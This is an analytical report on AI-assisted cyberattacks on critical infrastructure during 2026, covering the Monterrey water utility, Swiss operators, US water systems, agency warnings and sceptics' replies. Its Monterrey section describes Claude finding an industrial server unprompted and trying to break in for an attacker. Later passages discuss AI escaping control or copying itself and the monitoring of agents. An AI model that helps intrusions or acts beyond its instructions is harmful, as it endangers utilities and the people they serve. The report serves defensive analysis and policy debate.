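An attack in Mexico provides some of the best evidence of what a model does when it comes across operational technology (OT) in a real network. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files. Dragos, an OT security company, analysed more than 350 of them, and its *AI in the Breach* describes what they revealed about the utility.

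The attacker broke into the utility's office network in January and asked Claude to gather information about it. Claude identified a server that connected this network to the industrial systems, although nobody had told it to look for one. It classified the server as an important target and tried to find a way in, but failed. Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the industrial systems.

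The attacker is confirmed to have used AI and compromised the office network, but their identity and aim remain unknown. The attack had no known effect on the water supply. Dragos concluded that AI saved the attacker time and effort but gave them no new ability to attack industrial systems. It also said that current models make operational technology (OT) more visible to attackers who are already inside an office network.

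Dragos's finding is more cautious than the Frenos study might suggest, but the two are compatible because Dragos examined one attack from January, while Frenos, probably using some newer models, tested plans that nobody carried out. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so its advice to buy more monitoring suits its business. Its statement that AI added no new industrial ability is easier to trust because it makes the threat look smaller.

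The most worrying detail may be that the attacker had shown no earlier interest in operational technology (OT). Claude pointed out the industrial server within hours. On their own, a thief who wanted only government records would probably have ignored it or not known what it was.

### The Swiss cases

On 24 November 2026, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the country's first attacks with AI agents. According to its *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, the victims included operators of critical infrastructure in at least two sectors, and the agents had compromised the victims' IT systems in every case the NCSC knew of.

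Two days later the centre's director, Florian Schütz, gave more detailed figures in a broadcast interview. According to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026), there had been five attacks, four of them successful. Three of the attacks targeted infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded. The centre didn't explain why its first notice had mentioned no failures. It may have learned of the fifth attack later.

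The true success rate of AI agents may be lower than four in five, because an organisation that blocks an agent may never notice the attempt, and so never report it. The centre probably also missed some victims among small and medium-sized companies, which report voluntarily. Its count of infrastructure operators may be more complete, because Swiss law has required them to report serious attacks since 2025.

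The Swiss government has confirmed the break-ins and the use of AI agents. It hasn't named the victims, and nobody has publicly identified the attackers. Vapor Panda used the ARTEX framework, but the centre mentioned ARTEX only as an example of such tools, so the cases can't be linked to that group. Officials reported no major disruption, and the notice describes compromised IT systems, not compromised OT. A minor interruption is possible, but there is no evidence that anyone lost power or water.

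The agents relied on known flaws and weak passwords. Schütz stressed that they "cannot get into a system" without a flaw (Constantin, 2026, *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*). The Swiss centre wants organisations to install critical fixes on internet-facing systems within 24 hours. That is very ambitious, since Verizon found that the median time to fix flaws that attackers were already exploiting was 43 days. It would often be impossible for a controller inside a plant.

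### Attacks on American water systems

The attacks with the clearest physical effects hit American water systems in the summer of 2026, but the evidence that AI contributed to them is weak. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reported flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater into the pipes. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said attackers had locked operators out of their controllers, which led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

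CISA recorded malicious activity against more than 100 water-sector systems in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). More than 30 of them were in Minnesota. Officials had no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe, according to *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* (Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI). By early August, the attacks had reached at least 12 states without causing widespread disruption, according to ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026). *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) describes the attacks as the suspected work of groups linked to Iran.

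In an advisory on 19 August, American agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts against one manufacturer's PLCs (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). The agencies thought the attackers were probably studying targets and preparing to disrupt them later. Sabin's August article links the advisory to the water attacks, and the same people may well be responsible for both, but the agencies did not say that AI had caused the loss of pressure in July.

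The July attackers may have had little need for AI. Since at least March, American agencies have tracked a group they believe is linked to Iran, and Help Net Security notes that its attacks on PLCs in water, energy and government facilities didn't require an exploit because the controllers were reachable from the internet. In November 2023, a group with ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guard took over a PLC at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and staff had to switch to manual control. AI might explain why attackers reached more places in 2026, but so might a larger team or a decision to cause more disruption.

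Brian Proctor, Frenos's chief executive, told Greig that the activity in the advisory was "the first half of an effects operation" and that the second half would take little effort. This may be true of shutting down an exposed pump, but it is less convincing for an attack meant to destroy equipment, because the attacker would still have to understand the industrial process and get past its safety systems.

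### Power, hospitals and military supply

A British power plant went offline for four days that summer. *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Iranian hackers were suspected. Sabin, citing *The Telegraph*, adds that the shutdown didn't affect the country's wider electricity supply. A specialist at Nozomi Networks had medium confidence that the same group was behind the American attacks. Neither Zorz nor Sabin names AI as a cause, so the case is evidence that cyberattacks endanger power plants, but not that AI contributes to the danger.

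A state can also attack energy systems without any known help from AI. In its review of 2025, Dragos reported that a group it calls ELECTRUM had attacked combined heat and power plants and renewable energy systems in Poland and tried to affect their operation. SecurityBrief US describes this as an expansion from power transmission into smaller, more scattered parts of the grid.

The clearest case of AI use in attacks on hospitals is the data theft and extortion by GTG-2002, though the report comes from Anthropic and not a government. Ordinary ransomware has already done more harm. In June 2024, an attack on Synnovis, a company that processes blood tests for London hospitals, forced them to postpone more than 10,000 appointments. The attackers didn't need to compromise medical devices to disrupt care, because doctors can't safely operate without test results.

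There is less evidence about military supply. Google's report of an AI hacking tool in the American aerospace sector, which DiMolfetta covered for Nextgov, doesn't show that the tool affected production. GTG-20006 stole information from makers of drone components, but such a theft doesn't necessarily disrupt production. In October, Nextgov reported in its headlines that the Pentagon was investigating freezer failures at military bases as a suspected cyberattack and that officials suspected Iran, but those headlines don't mention AI.

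| Case | Use of AI | Who was responsible | Physical operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey water utility | Confirmed by Dragos from the attacker's files | Unknown | No known effect; attempt to reach OT failed |
| Swiss infrastructure operators | Confirmed by the Swiss government | Unknown | No major disruption |
| US water systems, July 2026 | Possible, but not confirmed | Suspected links to Iran | Pressure loss, flooding, manual operation |
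| PLCs in the August advisory | Confirmed by US agencies | Not attributed | Probably preparation for later disruption |
| British power plant | None named | Suspected Iranian hackers | Offline for four days |
| US aerospace organisation | Reported by Google | Not named | No reported effect |
| US military freezers | None named | Officials suspect Iran | Failures; cause under investigation |
| Electric car chargers | Confirmed by Anthropic in the wider operation | ShinyHunters affiliates | Attackers claimed control of the current; no confirmed effect |

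There is no public proof that AI caused physical damage or stopped a service in any of these cases. Most of the confirmed AI use was in attacks that reached office systems. In most of the attacks with confirmed physical effects, nobody has established that AI helped. This pattern could change quickly, and it may partly reflect the limits of what investigators can see. For example, a small waterworks that loses control of a pump will restore the water first, and may have no records showing whether a model wrote the attacker's code.

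### What has held attackers back

Water systems have been badly protected for years, yet serious sabotage is still rare. Attackers may have lacked the skill, the labour or a motive, or they may have feared retaliation. Each kind of attacker is held back by a different constraint, and AI affects these constraints differently.

Criminals have mostly lacked a motive to attack critical infrastructure. They want money, and a small water company was rarely worth the effort. Meserole expects automation to change that. AI makes it easier to extort the company that supplies a town's water, though it doesn't give criminals a reason to poison the water. A victim that has to restore a vital service quickly may also be more willing to pay.

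More extortion could cause more accidental service interruptions. If criminals broke into 200 infrastructure operators a year and unintentionally interrupted a service in 2% of cases, they would cause four interruptions. If AI agents let them break into 1,000, they would cause 20 at the same rate. The rate might also rise. In Yu and colleagues' trial, people with AI were much more likely to attack systems outside the permitted area, and an agent that strayed this way could disrupt old industrial equipment just by probing it. Criminals still have some reason to be careful, since DarkSide attracted a lot of unwelcome attention when Colonial Pipeline shut down.

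States with the skill to attack critical infrastructure may also have a motive, but they fear retaliation, so many would rather prepare access for a crisis than use it in peacetime. Dragos found that several state-aligned groups began mapping how industrial processes work in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*. These groups collected enough information to interfere with physical equipment. Another group, KAMACITE, spent months studying industrial devices in the United States.

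This preparation takes a lot of labour because each plant is different, and AI agents can supply that labour. A state that could once study ten power plants might now study a hundred. GTG-1002's targets already included chemical manufacturers, though Anthropic described the campaign as espionage. AI could also indirectly weaken a government's fear of retaliation, if the government came to believe that others would blame a gang or an activist for its attack.

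Skill has mattered more for less capable states. Suspected Iranian hackers have long studied American infrastructure, and their attacks this year caused limited disruption. A model that explains unfamiliar controllers might let them do more damage. But we can't tell from outside whether they lacked the skill to do more this year or chose to stop.

AI may remove the most important constraint on hybrid actors and activists, which is their lack of specialist knowledge. These groups may want to cause visible disruption, and may fear retaliation less than a government does because they have no territory to lose and can deny working for anyone. The Aliquippa attackers, for instance, presented themselves as activists. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* quotes a specialist, Thielemann, who fears that activists or "anyone determined enough" could now learn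 how industrial control works from public documents.

The Monterrey case gives Thielemann's worry some support, since a model identified an industrial system for an attacker who showed no knowledge of such systems. But identifying a system is much easier than damaging it without the operators noticing, and the attacker in Monterrey didn't get in. The near-term risk from such groups is probably more attacks like those in July, which locked operators out and interrupted supplies in many small places at once, rather than a carefully planned explosion.

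### Help for small operators

Small operators are the hardest to help because there are so many. The United States has about 152,000 public water systems, many without defences, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. A specialist who spent two days at each system could visit about 110 in a working year, so visiting them all would take one specialist nearly 1,400 years. Some systems matter less because they serve only a campsite or a roadside restaurant, but visiting even half of them would take about 700 years.

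Sabin lists several offers of help from the autumn of 2026 that aim to reduce costs or provide resources. The White House and frontier AI companies started initiatives, and the consultancy Accenture set up a foundation with Dragos and SANS to protect American utilities. Utilities can also apply to Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for verified defenders. DEF CON Franklin, a volunteer project that grew out of a hacking conference, sends security specialists to water utilities for free.

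A model could help a utility list its equipment, find known flaws and work out which to fix first. Alspach reports that AI is giving defenders new ways to protect operational technology, which has always been hard to secure. But someone at the utility has to check the model's advice, because a mistaken change can stop a pump, just as an attack can.

Some of the most useful measures don't involve AI. CISA wants operators to take exposed controllers off the internet as soon as possible, which would have prevented many of the July attacks. Disconnecting a device can be cheap, but the operator has to know that it is exposed. Greig reports that most users of PLCs don't know, because an outside supplier made the connection. A supplier that serves fifty utilities could correct the same mistake at all of them, so helping suppliers may protect more people for the same money.

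In *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (October 2026), Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky propose stronger defences for large utilities, hands-on help for small ones, and federal support for both. The OT Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, also wants more money for poor operators, along with protection for old equipment that nobody can update and stricter security standards for new products. Its members have a commercial interest because they would sell some of that protection, but the equipment is still outdated.

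Grants may not be enough without mandatory security requirements. ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* reports that specialists called for both after the July attacks. Under President Biden, the US Environmental Protection Agency had tried to require basic security at water utilities, but it withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. A fair objection to such rules is that a town of 800 people can't pay for a security programme. Sabin reports that cuts to federal cybersecurity resources and doubts about future grants have since made it harder for local governments to pay for one voluntarily.

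Operators can also prepare for an attack that gets through. The FBI found that the damage at a water system depended partly on whether staff could switch to manual operation. A utility can practise this once or twice a year, keep paper copies of its procedures and arrange to borrow staff from neighbouring utilities. Most organisations in the SANS survey could fully sustain manual operation for only two days, and the British plant was offline for four.

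## Official warnings and expert disagreement

National cyber agencies know things about attacks that outsiders don't, such as what spies have intercepted or which victims have kept a breach quiet. Their judgement has some value even when they publish no evidence, but readers have to take part of it on trust. The American and British governments relied on secret intelligence when they wrongly claimed in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and again when they correctly warned in 2022 that Russia would invade Ukraine, despite doubts from many outside experts.

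Agencies also have good reason to warn early. Preparing for an attack makes sense if:

chance of the attack × loss that preparation would prevent > cost of preparation

If preparation costs a company £50,000 and would prevent a £1 million loss from an attack, it is worthwhile when the chance of that attack is above 5%. An agency could therefore be right to warn of an attack that has only a 10% chance of happening. Agencies may also face an inquiry if they miss a major attack, but they usually face only complaints if they warn too soon.

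The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ and separate from the Swiss centre of the same name. The NCSC's assessments combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources, according to its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026). British assessors also use standard terms for probability, such as "highly likely" for roughly 80 to 90%, which makes their forecasts easier to check.

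In 2025 the NCSC forecast that, until 2027, AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods, without creating new kinds of attack. This has held up well so far, since GTG-1002 and Vapor Panda both relied on familiar methods. The NCSC also expected that, in the near term, only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations. That looks less secure now that a lone activist has used Claude to help develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw, though "full potential" is vague enough that the NCSC could still defend its forecast.

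### The warnings of 2026

In March 2026 the NCSC and AISI published joint advice for defenders. According to AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, AI's progress had immediate implications for security, and defenders could use AI for tasks such as hardening systems and improving threat detection. In April the British government wrote to business leaders, recommending the same precautions against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones, according to WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*.

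In May, NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) made a more specific prediction, telling organisations to expect a surge of fixes for flaws that had built up over decades. The surge came within months, and by October Microsoft had fixed more flaws in one month than in any earlier full year. This is probably the clearest success among the year's predictions, though it was also one of the easier ones to make, because many of the people looking for flaws were defenders who planned to report them.

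On 4 June a US House subcommittee held a hearing on AI and critical infrastructure. Meserole, who represented an organisation that AI developers support, testified that recent progress should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025, researchers had predicted that by early 2026 the best models would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test. At the start of that year, the leading models scored about 80%, and Mythos Preview later scored 93%.

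The forecast was good, but it was about repairing software, not attacking networks. AISI and Epoch AI both found that Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend on cyber tests. Meserole may therefore be right about general ability and still understate how suddenly attack ability improved. This matters to governments because they can plan for a steady trend but need a safety margin for jumps.

Meserole also warned Congress about small infrastructure operators and distillation. Attackers disrupted many American water systems the following month, but nobody has established that AI helped them. The distillation warning has better support, because Anthropic later accused seven Chinese laboratories of it.

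The most widely reported warning came on 22 June from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the heads of the five countries' cyber agencies told business leaders that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence within months rather than years.

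The agencies didn't say how many months, how likely this was or what would count as a transformation. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* and Quartz both report that the agencies expected attack abilities like those of Claude Fable 5 to reach the public within a year, but the published statement names no model and gives no such deadline. CyberScoop also points out that the agencies cited no secret sources, so outsiders can't tell whether the agencies knew more than independent experts.

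Later events have supported both versions of the prediction. By November an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had matched Mythos 5, the restricted version of Fable 5, on some of AISI's cyber ranges. OpenAI's Astra models then solved Zero Energy. Constantin reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, responded to the statement with a less accurate claim, that China was months, "if not now weeks", from matching American AI. In cyber skills, a Chinese model took about five months to match the American models of June, and by then OpenAI had released better ones.

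In November the NCSC shifted its warnings to physical services. *Cyber chief* (NCSC, 2026) predicted AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years and said "tech on the cheap" was leaving organisations exposed. *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the attackers would probably be Russia, China and other hostile states. Three weeks after the NCSC's warning, Switzerland confirmed that AI agents had broken into infrastructure operators there. Those attacks caused no major disruption, and a similar attack in Britain would fulfil the NCSC's prediction even if nobody lost power or water.

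The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, also saw a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. Outsiders will be able to check this against the centre's figures. It handled 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, so an unprecedented rise would have to be steeper than that.

The centre responded to Zero Energy on 1 December with NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which was addressed to all organisations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) describes its main judgements:

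- It is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into a proportion of British company networks. The most exposed are those that don't meet standards such as Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic security.
- Such attacks would probably be detectable, and the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.
- Open-weight models will probably have similar abilities during 2027.
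- Any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

The NCSC advised organisations to take whatever they can off the internet and to fix the rest within hours. It also told them to assume that someone may already have broken into any old, internet-exposed system that they can't scan, fix or monitor. Only a few days have passed, so it is too early to judge the NCSC's predictions. They are more useful than the Five Eyes statement because the NCSC explained which networks are at risk and what the test didn't show.

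### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can accept nearly all of the test results and still think the alarm is excessive. Most intrusions, including those by AI agents in Switzerland, still exploit known flaws, weak passwords and other weaknesses that ordinary precautions would address. Sceptics can also point out that nobody was defending Zero Energy.

Alarm can also lead people to spend money badly. Suppose a local council has £60,000 for security. After reading warnings that AI hackers are unstoppable, it might buy an AI monitoring product that nobody has time to operate. Replacing its unsupported servers would have protected it better against both AI agents and ordinary criminals.

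For *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) interviewed several security specialists who are tired of predictions of doom. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne takes the recent break-ins by AI agents seriously, but complains that people are using them as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments" when companies should be strengthening their systems.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet by building a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei didn't explain how the agents would break in, keep control or escape the police. Requiring that kind of explanation is a good standard for any warning, and the Five Eyes statement wouldn't meet it either.

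Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, dismissed the related fear that a leading model could copy itself across the internet so that nobody could switch it off. The best models need very expensive specialised machines, which exist almost only in data centres. Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, thinks companies can manage harmful behaviour by monitoring agents and limiting what they are allowed to do, though the agents would lose some speed and ability.

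These are strong arguments against the idea that AI will escape and seize the internet, but they apply less to criminals and spies who use it. An attacker can rent a suitable machine or use a stolen account, so the model doesn't need to copy itself. And a gang that runs its own copy won't limit the model's permissions to protect the public.

### The replies

Horne agrees with the sceptics that AI hasn't produced new ways to attack. But Woollacott reports that he worries attackers can now discover weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long. The number of victims could therefore rise sharply even without new methods.

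Basic controls work, but they don't help organisations that haven't adopted them. Even an organisation with a sensible process for installing fixes can be too slow. Quartz, citing Reuters, reports that CISA gave American federal agencies 72 hours to fix critical network flaws, while the median time to fix flaws in Verizon's data was 43 days.

The lack of defenders in tests is a better objection, and the NCSC accepts it. But detection helps only if someone responds in time.

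The agencies' recommendations give little support to the sceptics' fear that alarm misdirects money. The Five Eyes asked leaders to reduce their systems' exposure to the internet, install fixes faster, deal with unsupported systems, control who has access and practise for incidents, and acknowledged that none of this was new. The sceptics' concern applies more to companies that sell security products, which may use the same warnings to promote something less useful.

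Results from later in 2026 have overtaken some sceptical claims made early in the year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for governments, found that AI couldn't reliably carry out long attacks without people, and that agents lost track of what they were doing and failed to recover from simple errors, TechInformed reports. These findings were a reasonable summary of the evidence at the time.

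| Claim in early 2026 | Later evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI can't reliably complete long, multi-stage attacks | The two Astra models solved Zero Energy in all 23 runs that finished | Whether they could do it against active defenders |
| Agents can't recover from simple errors without help | The Astra models repaired their own tools | How often agents fail in real attacks |
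| Nobody has reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish | Google reported exploit_agent in November | How often such attacks happen; people still have to build and start the system |

Even before these results, the lack of fully autonomous attacks was a weak reason to feel safe. Chris Anley of the security company NCC Group told TechInformed that attackers were already using AI to find flaws and develop exploits, which let them launch more attacks with less expertise.

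### Slower releases or stronger defences

The factual dispute is now less about what models can do in tests than about how much harm they will cause. If losses rose at organisations that already have good basic security, that would be strong evidence against the sceptics' view. Officials would have to reconsider their warnings if open-weight models matched the Astra models in 2027 and serious incidents did not increase, unless better defences explained the lack of an increase.

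People who agree about the facts can still disagree about policy. Amodei wants to slow frontier AI development, while a guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, argues that the kind of capability Claude Mythos has is likely to spread. It notes that OpenAI also had a specialised cyber model and that China's 360 Digital Security Group had reported progress with its own system for finding vulnerabilities. If so, restricting one company's model can delay the spread of this capability but not prevent it.

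In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan consider societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. In cybersecurity, resilience means that an organisation can withstand an attack, limit the damage and recover. The three expect AI to keep improving quickly, so their case for resilience doesn't depend on doubting its abilities. They argue that how quickly AI affects society will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities.

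The main advantage of resilience is that it doesn't require an accurate forecast. A tested backup is useful whether powerful open-weight models arrive in 2027 or 2030, and whether the attacker is an AI agent or a person with a stolen password. Slowing releases is less certain to help, because it depends on competitors also waiting and on defenders using the extra time to prepare.

However, slow organisational change may hurt defenders more than attackers, since a small gang can adopt new tools faster than a hospital can. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. Much of hacking is easy to check, since an exploit either works or doesn't, so by their reasoning AI should improve at it quickly.

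AI can also speed up some defensive work. TechInformed reports that AI systems in an August 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted and fixed 43. This is encouraging, but the contest didn't involve persuading thousands of organisations to install the fixes.

Governments can delay a dangerous release and strengthen defences at the same time, but the two policies conflict when a restriction keeps a useful tool from small defenders, or when politicians delay a release instead of paying for repairs. According to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*, Horne thinks AI's long-term effect on security could be positive if technology suppliers use it to find flaws. A delay is of little use unless suppliers spend the time finding flaws this way before attackers get the same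 tools.
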